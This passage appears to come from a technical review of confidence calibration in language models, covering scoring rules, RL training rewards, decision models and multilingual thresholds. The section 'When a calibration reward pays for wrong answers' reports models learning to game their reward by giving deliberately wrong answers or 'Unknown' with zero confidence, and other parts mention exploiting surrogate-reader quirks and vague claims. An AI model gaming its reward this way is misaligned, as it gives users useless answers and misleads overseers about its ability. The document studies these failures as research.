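Asking people for a forecast at every step would take too long, and even asking Claude would be expensive. Two smaller models therefore acted as a surrogate reader. One extracted the possible answers from a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. They learned from Claude's forecasts on texts for 20,000 questions. The second model rated answers separately, so its probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. Band and colleagues added two penalties to deal with this and with the surrogate's other flaws:

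$$\log \tilde f(x,z)_y \;-\; \lambda\,\Big|1-\sum_{k}\tilde f(x,z)_k\Big| \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(z\mid q)}{\pi_0(z\mid q)}.$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the surrogate reader, $\pi(z\mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes text $z$, and $\pi_0$ is the model from the first stage.

The first penalty stops the model from writing texts that lead the surrogate to rate every answer as likely. Multiplying a forecast whose probabilities sum to 1 by $s>1$ raises the log score by $\ln s$, which is less than $s-1$, but increases the penalty by $\lambda(s-1)$, so inflating the forecast lowers the penalized score whenever $\lambda$ is at least 1. Band and colleagues prove that the score with this penalty is strictly proper for any $\lambda>1$, and they used $\lambda=5$. The last term, averaged over texts, is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its first-stage version. This makes it harder for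 the model to increase its reward by exploiting quirks of the surrogate that a real reader wouldn't share.

### Results on trivia, science and biographies

The main baseline was a version of Llama trained by reinforcement learning to write paragraphs containing the correct answer. The tests used held-out TriviaQA questions and three datasets not used in training: questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, science exam questions (SciQ) and biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ). Claude acted as the reader, except in one test where people did. The models also wrote biographies of 500 people, and Claude checked each claim against Wikipedia.

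| Test (accuracy / ECE) | Trained for correctness | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.404 | 57.4% / 0.163 | 60.1% / 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
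| Biographies | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

These were strong results in 2024 for text of this length. Training on readers' forecasts lowered the calibration error in every test without lowering accuracy. The finished model also did about as well on TriviaQA as the slower method (ECE 0.112) of writing eight paragraphs and having Claude summarise them each time.

The comparison with the model trained for correctness exaggerates the benefit of the second stage. That model rarely hedged, so the simulated evaluation gave all its answers a confidence of 1, and its ECE equals its error rate. Any reasonable hedging would have reduced it. On TriviaQA, the first stage accounted for most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning then lowered the ECE from 0.166 to 0.108. Calibration was also much worse on unfamiliar material, and on the biomedical questions stated confidence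 and accuracy still differed by about 34 percentage points on average.

### What the reward pays for and what ECE leaves out

The log score rewards text that helps a reader tell which answer is right, but ECE doesn't. Band and colleagues point out that a model would have a perfect ECE if its confidences all equalled its average accuracy. Like forecaster A's predictions, those confidences wouldn't help anyone spot a false answer.

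Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model's preferred answer is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the rest. If the text always gives 75% confidence, ECE is zero and the average log penalty is 0.56. If it gives 95% on the first half and 55% on the second, ECE is still zero, but the penalty falls to 0.44.

Band and colleagues therefore also show reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence. A model with a single confidence level would appear as one point. On TriviaQA, their model's points covered a wide range of confidences and stayed close to the diagonal. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, go further and treat a model whose confidences cluster tightly as uncalibrated for practical purposes.

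A diagram still doesn't give a single figure for comparing models. Band and colleagues rejected the log score for evaluation because readers sometimes gave the correct answer zero probability, which makes the penalty infinite. The squared error of the reader's top answer would have been finite. Their comparison with GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, shows why such a measure is needed. Given eight examples of summaries with confidences, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.119 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than the trained Llama model's 0.108. But GPT-4's answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the Llama model, so most users would have been better off with GPT-4.

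### Literal readers and vague claims

The human test used 1,008 questions, each with texts from three models. Band and colleagues told the readers to ignore what they already knew and interpret the texts literally. But a real doctor would combine a note with an examination of the patient, and the combined forecast may be miscalibrated even if the text is calibrated.

The selection of readers also favoured agreement with the simulation. Of 117 candidates, 15 passed two qualifying rounds of unambiguous examples. The researchers later removed five of them, along with their answers, because they agreed too little with Claude. Even among those who stayed, the correlation between human and simulated confidence was only 0.63 for the finished model. The two ECE figures, 0.116 and 0.108, are close even though people and Claude often read individual texts differently.

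The readers didn't make any decisions, either. They received the question, the correct answer and the text, then reported the text's highest confidence and whether its top answer was right. This tests whether people can extract probabilities from a paragraph, which is easy when it contains percentages. Vaguer phrases were more common in the biographies, so Claude interpreted them using a list from a 1990 study of how people understand such phrases, with "likely" counted as 75% and "possible" as 30%. Band and colleagues suggest adapting such phrases to particular groups of users.

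The questions are a weak substitute for real decisions because each request was based on the question used to score the text. A model asked to write about "the gene that is most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease" can guess what the reader will want to know, but someone who asks for a clinical note may later face a question that the request didn't mention. The reward also depended on only one question per text, so the text's other claims could be miscalibrated or useless without affecting the reward.

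Some of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from vaguer claims. Band and colleagues found that a higher proportion of their models' claims were correct but less precise. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the finished model expressed certainty about his "profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. That claim is hard to refute, but it is of little use to a reader with a specific question. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) is about this trade-off between factuality and specificity.

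*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores every sentence instead of one question. The model puts a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a fact-checking model with access to evidence rates how true the sentence is. The reward is the average log score, combined with smaller rewards for properties such as informativeness. Software can use numbers in a fixed place more easily than hedges in the prose. The paper also reports better calibration than methods that compare many samples, at about 20 times the speed. But the calibration reward doesn't penalise a false sentence if its confidence is low. It also doesn't measure whether a sentence helps a reader answer anything.

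A reader can supply a reward without giving probabilities. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), one model writes a summary and a second model answers questions from it. The first model's reward depends on how closely these answers match the correct ones. The second model stays fixed during training, so the two can't develop a code that other readers wouldn't understand.

### When a calibration reward pays for wrong answers

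Most later work has trained models to give a short answer with a numerical confidence. The usual reward for such tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which makes a guess as good as a well-founded answer and never worse than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence $c$. If $s$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

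$$s-(c-s)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $c=p$, which gives $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

Adding a log score to the same reward can give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of $0.5-\ln 2\approx-0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 would receive about 0. Band and colleagues' reward also uses the log score, but it avoids this problem because it depends on the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. A model that wrote nonsense and expressed no confidence in it would receive the worst possible score.

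Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn this trick. They took questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, removed two source paragraphs from each, and trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on them.

| Reward | Deliberate error pays below this chance of being right | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
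|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error or log score alone | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Where deliberate errors were rewarded, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated because that answer is never right. A language model can improve its score this way because it produces the answers on which its confidence is judged, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather.

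Tan and colleagues also describe all the rewards that avoid this fault. Imagine users with different thresholds $t$. Each relies on an answer if its stated confidence exceeds $t$, gains 1 if it is right and loses $t/(1-t)$ if it is wrong. Users who don't rely on the answer get 0. Combining these users with weights $w(t)\ge 0$ gives the rewards

$$\text{right: }\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad \text{wrong: }-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

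Every reward without the fault has this form, apart from constants that are the same for right and wrong answers or higher for right ones. The squared-error version corresponds to $w(t)=2(1-t)$. As before, a proper score corresponds to a crowd of users, but now no user may gain from a wrong answer, so the best possible result of a deliberate error is that users ignore it.

Another way to prevent the trick is to fix the answer before scoring the model's confidence in it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) does this with a log score. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains directly on a form of squared error that compares the possible confidence words with whether the answer was right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when the correct labels are known, direct training reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less random variation. Reinforcement learning is needed when the only feedback is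 the result of the action taken.

### How much the stated confidence helps

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar version of HotpotQA. With correctness as the only reward, accuracy was 63.0% and ECE was 0.37. Adding the squared-error term reduced ECE to 0.03 and accuracy to 62.1%. On six other datasets, training for correctness alone raised average ECE from the original model's 0.40 to 0.46, while adding the squared-error term lowered it to 0.21. Using a separate model to predict whether answers were right gave fairly similar ECEs, 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but required running a second large model.

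The confidences are less informative than the ECE of 0.03 may suggest. The model's squared error on HotpotQA was 0.21. If it had given every answer a confidence of 62.1%, its ECE would have been 0 and its squared error about 0.235. Distinguishing right answers from wrong ones therefore lowered the squared error by only about a tenth.

A single confidence also doesn't help a doctor see what else the diagnosis could be. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, each with its own confidence. On a dataset of medical diagnoses, the ECE for its first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for a model trained to give one answer and 0.34 for one trained only for correctness. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On incomplete HotpotQA questions, its ECE was worse, at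 0.31 instead of 0.13. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

### Training forecasters of real events

News events provide a cleaner test because the model can't influence whether they happen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about politics, business, sport and other subjects. The model saw only information from before a cut-off date and made eight forecasts for each question. Training favoured the forecasts with above-average scores. They tested five proper scores on 965 further questions, of which 28.5% resolved to yes. The last row of the table shows the result of forecasting 28.5% for every question.

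| Training reward | Squared error | Log penalty | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Squared error | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), weight on low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), weight near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
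| Constant 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training roughly doubled the model's advantage in squared error over the constant forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039. The true probability is the best forecast under all five rewards, but they produced different forecasters. The weakest was trained with a reward that came almost entirely from thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Under that reward, a model gains little by distinguishing a 3% chance from a 15% chance, a distinction that matters when most of the events don't happen.

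The differences among the other four are small, and the main comparison used only one training run per score. The number of tokens the models wrote during training also varied about sevenfold, so the choice of score may not explain every difference.

Forecasting systems increasingly look for evidence themselves. *AlphaBet* (2026) divides their shortcomings into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability supported by all the available documents and the probability supported by what the system found. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability supported by what the system found and the probability it reports. A system that finds nothing useful and reports the base rate has no reporting gap, but it may have a large information gap.

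### What people do with stated confidence

Whether people make better decisions is a separate question from whether a model's confidence is calibrated. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that calibration alone is often not enough to assess the risk of overreliance, and that researchers also need to measure people's behaviour. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their decisions when an AI system's certainty was high. The effect was statistically clear but small, with average confidence on a seven-point scale of about 5.9 when certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference might have been much larger if participants had taken the system's certainty at face value.

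*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing people a model's confidence helped them decide how far to trust it, but wasn't enough to improve their joint decisions with the model. The researchers adjusted a calibrated model using prospect theory, which holds that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. They report that this improved people's decisions. Such an adjustment can make the displayed number miscalibrated, but it still fits Band and colleagues' definition if the forecast the reader makes from it is calibrated.

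## Language models that return probabilities over answers or options

A program that uses a language model often needs only a rating, a category or a yes-or-no answer. It can then work directly with the probabilities of a few possible answers, without a reader having to turn a paragraph into a forecast. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) calibrates these probabilities for ordinary models that write text. Since September 2026, several companies have also offered "decision models", which output a probability for each option and write no text.

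### From texts to a small set of answers

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts, so nobody could collect enough data to calibrate a distribution over all of them. Many texts also mean the same thing. "Very harmful, so five" and "Definitely a five" both give a rating of 5, but calibration over texts would treat them as different outcomes.

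Tomov and colleagues map each response to one of a small set of answers, which depends on the task. The answers could be ratings from 0 to 4, or the choices "call a tool", "ask for more information" and "decline". To estimate the model's probabilities for a query, they sample 20 responses and count the answers. If 12 responses give a rating of 4 and 8 give a rating of 3, the estimated distribution $q$ is 60% for 4 and 40% for 3.

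The model is task calibrated if, among all queries with the same $q$, the right answers are distributed as $q$. This is full calibration on the small set, so the program can calculate its average loss in advance. The guarantee doesn't extend to single answers.

### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss

The program still has to pick one answer from the distribution. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the one with the lowest expected loss:

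$$a^*(q)=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ell(a,y)\big].$$

This is the same as the best response, with the answer as the action. If the loss is 1 for any wrong answer, the best response is the most probable answer. If the loss is the distance between two ratings, it is the median.

In the example, the median is 4, with an expected error of 0.4. Suppose that when the samples split this way, the right rating is 4 in 30% of cases, 3 in 50% and 2 in 20%. Answering 4 then has an average error of 0.9, and answering 3 has one of 0.5. The program should therefore replace $q$ with the observed frequencies $f(q)$ before it chooses. This gives the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only $q$, because $f(q)$ is the true distribution of the right answer given $q$ and the program picks the best answer for each $q$.

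The task calibration error (TCE) is the average loss that this correction removes:

$$\mathrm{TCE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^*(q),y)-\ell(a^*(f(q)),y)\big].$$

For the queries in the example, the difference is $0.9-0.5=0.4$. Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the largest such difference over all bounded losses, while TCE uses only the task's own loss. TCE is in the same units as that loss, so a TCE of 0.083 on multiple-choice questions means that recalibration could prevent errors on 8.3% of them.

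Estimating $f$ separately for each $q$ is rarely possible, because 20 samples over five ratings can produce 10,626 different distributions. Tomov and colleagues instead use labelled examples to fit Dirichlet calibration, the flexible transformation that Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline.

### Results on ratings, questions and tool use

The experiments used four open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table compares minimum Bayes risk decoding before and after recalibration for two of them. Lower values are better in the first four rows, and higher values are better in the others.

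| Task | Gemma 3 12B, before | Gemma 3 12B, after | Qwen3 30B, before | Qwen3 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a response's correctness (error) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rating correctness and helpfulness (total error) | 1.89 | 1.26 | 2.11 | 1.21 |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences (error) | 1.01 | 0.65 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Questions with several right answers (error) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
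| Multiple-choice questions, MMLU (accuracy) | 80.1% | 89.7% | 78.5% | 88.3% |
| Whether to call a tool (accuracy) | 68.9% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Answer or abstain, TriviaQA (score) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Answer or abstain, SimpleQA (score) | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

Recalibration improved the result in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task. Part of the gain comes from using labelled examples, which the original models didn't have. On sentence similarity, picking the most probable answer from Qwen3 30B's recalibrated distribution lowers the error from 1.18 to 0.70, and taking the loss into account when picking the answer lowers it only to 0.67. Taking the loss into account helps more when the model rates correctness and helpfulness together. On that task, picking the most probable answer after recalibration lowers the error from 2.11 to 1.37, and taking the loss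 into account lowers it to 1.21.

On the multiple-choice questions, the correction uses only the probabilities of the letters a to d, not the question itself, so the gain of nearly ten percentage points must come from patterns in how the models choose letters. Zhao and colleagues' decision calibration algorithm did nearly as well as Dirichlet calibration on most tasks, but on these questions it raised Qwen3 30B's accuracy only to 81.4%.

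TCE predicted the size of the improvements well, and ECE mostly did not. TCE's success is partly expected, because it estimates the available improvement, but the estimates are rough. For Gemma 3 12B on the multiple-choice questions, one estimator gives 0.040 and another 0.129, while accuracy rose by 0.096.

In the last two rows of the table, the model gains 1 for a right answer, loses 1/3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining, so it should answer when its chance of being right is at least 25%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, three of the four models abstained on every question after recalibration. Their scores rose to 0 and their TCE fell to 0, but they were useless as a source of answers. Task calibration doesn't rule this out, because forecaster A would satisfy it too.

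Recalibration also doesn't reliably help identify wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues ranked answers by expected loss and checked whether the worst-ranked ones had the highest actual loss. Recalibration improved this ranking on some datasets and worsened it on others.

### Models that output a probability for each option

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial model for software that has to choose between known options. The calling program supplies a text or record, a question and a list of options, such as paying, holding or rejecting an invoice. Jev returns a probability for each option. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the release and found that Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost. The early studies didn't show that this kind of output is more accurate than the probabilities a comparable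 language model assigns to the same options.

Programs commonly act on a model's top option when its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise pass the case to a person or a stronger model. A threshold of 0.9 suits a company if having a person review a case costs it a tenth as much as an error.

Developers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE) of the top option's probability, which measures confidence calibration. This is enough for a company that either accepts an answer or abstains at a fixed cost, but not if some errors are worse than others. Suppose a model gives an invoice probabilities of 0.7 for paying, 0.25 for holding and 0.05 for rejecting. The company loses 20 by paying an invoice that it should have rejected, and 2 by having a person check one. The expected loss from paying is $0.05\times20=1$, which is less than the loss from a check, so the company pays. If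 such invoices should actually be held in 5% of cases and rejected in 25%, paying loses 5 on average. The ECE is still zero, because the top answer is right 70% of the time, as predicted.

### Calibration that changes with the task

Rafe and Das (2026) independently compared eight decision models in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. The first task was 2,000 workflow decisions, such as how to process an invoice. In the second, the models had to match each of 600 requests to one of 150 intents, such as checking an account balance. The table also includes Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary language model that stated its probabilities in text. "Automatable" is the largest share of decisions that a program could accept with at most 5% errors, using the threshold that works best in hindsight.

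| Model | Workflows: accuracy | ECE | Automatable | Intents: accuracy | ECE | Automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.2% | 0.033 | 13% | 91.3% | 0.032 | 93% |
| Kev-9B | 71.2% | 0.087 | 12% | 85.0% | 0.377 | 61% |
| Nimble-9B | 68.5% | 0.057 | 20% | 86.0% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Laya (multilingual) | 34.9% | 0.279 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.031 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.1% | 0.106 | 12% | 94.2% | 0.022 | 97% |

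On the intent task, Laya has about the same ECE as Jev but is almost never right. The descriptions of the 150 options exceeded its input limit, so it chose largely by an option's position in the list and gave each choice a very low probability. Its ECE is low for the same reason as forecaster A's.

Kev-9B resembles forecaster C. Its developer's documentation reports an ECE of 0.042 on unfamiliar data. The model's built-in temperature, fitted on questions with few options, makes its probabilities less extreme. With 150 options, it makes them far too low and raises the ECE from 0.051 to 0.377. A program that used Kev-9B with a threshold of 0.9 would then send many correct answers to a person. But the model tends to give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, so a user with labelled examples could lower the threshold and automate 61% of the requests.

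Jev's probabilities were close to calibrated on both tasks in the table but had an ECE of 0.251 on four social-science tasks, such as judging politeness or predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack. Fitting a temperature to labelled examples from each task reduced the ECE to 0.038. Even so, apart from two models that had trained on one of the datasets, no model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to automate more than 17% of the cases in any of these tasks with at most 5% errors.

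Even the names of the options can change the results. Rafe and Das swapped the labels "yes" and "no" without changing the options' descriptions. This reversed 50.5% of Jev's answers to yes-or-no workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when they repeated a request. Neutral labels such as random letters had almost no effect on Jev, so its probabilities are safer to use when the labels have no meaning of their own.

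### How a pooled error hides the differences

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer on two equally common tasks. It is right 97% of the time on the first and 83% on the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) over both tasks together is zero. A company that loses 1 per wrong answer and pays 0.1 per human review would expect to lose 0.1 per case by automating either task. It would actually lose 0.03 on the first and 0.17 on the second, so it should leave the second to its staff. To detect this, the company must check calibration within each task, which amounts to multicalibration with the tasks as groups.

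In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) reports this effect for a family of decision models designed for European languages. Over 20,044 test questions from 11 datasets, the largest model had an accuracy of 87.5% and an ECE of 0.016. The weighted average of the ECEs calculated within each dataset was 0.035. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions by up to 9 percentage points and underconfident on grammar by up to 7. The two smaller models erred in the same directions. No single temperature can correct both errors, and the best temperature for individual datasets would range from about 0.25 to 2.5.

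Imam founded the company that sells Zuse and used these datasets to choose between versions of the models, so the overall accuracy may be overstated. But this does not obviously explain why the errors have opposite signs on different tasks, and Rafe and Das found the same masking in models from other developers. Temperature scaling reduced the pooled error on the social-science tasks to between 0.026 and 0.038 for every decision model, but errors on individual tasks were as high as 0.105.

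High accuracy doesn't guarantee that many cases can be automated either. On Swiss court rulings, Zuse's largest model was right 78.7% of the time, slightly less than the 79.3% from always answering no. A program could automate only 1.5% of these cases with at most 5% errors. Across datasets and models, the share of cases that could be automated was more closely related to the improvement in accuracy over a trivial answer than to accuracy itself, and most closely related to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

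### Choosing a threshold that holds

The automatable shares for Zuse use thresholds chosen on the same cases used to measure the errors. When Imam applied a threshold chosen on one half of an English benchmark to the other half, the error rate rose from 5% to 8.9%. Doing the same with the halves swapped gave an error rate of 2.4%, so that threshold was stricter than necessary.

Rafe and Das tested a method that guarantees, with at least 90% probability, an error rate of at most 5% on new cases of the same kind. It fixes 50 candidate thresholds in advance, tests each on labelled data and keeps the lowest one for which the data rule out an error rate above 5%, after allowing for the number of tests. For Jev, the guarantee reduced the automated share of intent requests from 93% to 53%, and of workflow decisions from 17% to 8%. The actual error rate on the intent requests was only 0.9%.

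The guarantee doesn't extend to requests of a different kind. Rafe and Das also sent 200 requests that matched none of the 150 intents. With an ordinary threshold that kept errors on the other requests near 5%, Jev confidently but wrongly assigned 31% of the unmatched requests to an intent. Adding an "out of scope" option reduced this share to 19.5%. Without that option, Kev-9B wrongly assigned only 1.5%, but it automated 61% of the legitimate requests, compared with Jev's 92%.

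A stronger model can handle the uncertain cases instead of a person. A small open model called this-that-model-1.0 passed a quarter of the intent requests to Jev. Together they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for Jev alone, though the difference may be due to chance. The combination cost 43% as much as using Jev for everything. The small model had an advantage because it came from a model trained on the same dataset. Kev-9B, which had no such training, passed on more than half of the requests, and the combination cost more than Jev alone without being more accurate.

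### One threshold for many languages

A company that serves customers in many languages may use the same confidence threshold for all of them. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this practice by giving decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages and applying a threshold of 0.9. When a user asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right intent in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so a program using that threshold would automate only the English request.

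| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated at 0.9, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Automated at 0.9, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Automated at 0.9, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| English lead when both answers are right (points) | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Automated with fitted thresholds, English | 58% | 81% | 87% |
| Automated with fitted thresholds, average of other languages | 41% | 63% | 68% |

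All 50 other languages had a lower automated share than English with all three models. Some difference is reasonable, because the models are less accurate in most other languages. But English still had an advantage in the fourth row of the table, which counts only requests that a model answered correctly in both English and the other language.

ECE didn't reveal the problem for gpt-6-luna. It was 0.040 in English and within 0.018 of that in every other language. ECE doesn't measure sharpness, and the model's probabilities can be less sharp in one language than in another. The Swahili speakers whose correct answers go to a person are worse off, since they might wait longer.

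Giving each language its own threshold, fitted to a 5% error rate, left English 17 to 19 percentage points ahead (last two rows). These thresholds also missed their target on new data about half the time. Translating each request into English first worked better. At the 0.9 threshold, it reduced English's lead on requests answered correctly in both versions to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, although English stayed ahead when the thresholds aimed for 5% errors.

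Yao and colleagues also found the gap on 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages and translated into English by people, so testing on translated requests doesn't fully explain it. When a model answered both versions correctly, a program would have automated the English translation 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the original.

A shared threshold can also let more errors through. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open decision models in 14 languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy among automated answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The share of answers automated fell from 85% to 80%, and restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil would have reduced it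 to 60%.

Imam found that language had almost no effect on Zuse's calibration. Across 26 European languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied by about as much as chance would produce. Du and colleagues found that overconfidence grew by less than one point in German, French and Spanish but by about three points in Tamil, Thai and Swahili. The two findings are compatible because Imam's comparison covered only European languages and only two tasks, reading comprehension and topic classification. Du and colleagues also found that accuracy in topic classification barely depends on language.

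The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how the test questions were translated. In Tamil reading comprehension, Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 15.3 points with human translations but only 6.2 points with translations by a language model. A company that tests a decision model on machine-translated questions may therefore underestimate the errors its customers will encounter.

### Acting on a stated probability

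In the examples so far, a program has applied the threshold. If a language model both estimates the probability and chooses the action, calibrated estimates are not enough, because the model may not act on them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, 2026) tested whether six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, each with at most 12 billion parameters, act on their own probability estimates.

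One case describes a student who failed all of their first-year courses. Offering academic support that turns out to be unnecessary costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is the better choice when the probability of dropping out is at least $100/(100+1000)$, or about 9%. The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability alone and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same facts and the costs, and asked for a probability and an action. They repeated this for 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them.

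The costs shouldn't affect the probability, but they did. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the stated probability moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation between answers would explain. This undermines any calibration test that asks for probabilities without mentioning the costs. A model might give well-calibrated answers in such a test, including 5% for this student, and then give 20% when the prompt includes the costs. The 20% would lead it to offer support, though the 5% from the test would not.

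The models also chose an action that contradicted the probability in the same response in a quarter to a half of their decisions, and the larger models did barely better. Letting them reason step by step reduced this rate to 5–8% for the three best models.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to repeat the probability they had given when the costs were left out, and to choose the action that follows from it. For models that answered directly, the excess movement in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points, including on subjects absent from training. Models trained to write out the calculation learned the decision rule best. Three of them contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs were presented in a familiar form. When the form was unfamiliar, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy, some did worse than before fine-tuning.

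This training doesn't use the real outcomes, so it makes the models consistent rather than accurate. A model would get a perfect score if it predicted the overall dropout rate for every student, whatever the costs, and acted on that rate.

A probability doesn't determine an action without the costs. In another test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the cases and replaced them with irrelevant details of the same length, such as how long the intervention takes. When a cost is missing, a model should state a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. When answering directly, the original models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but models trained for this task still made the wrong choice in 12% to 27% of the cases with complete information. Using one fine-tuned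 model to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases gave the right result in 88% to 99% of all cases for five of the six models.
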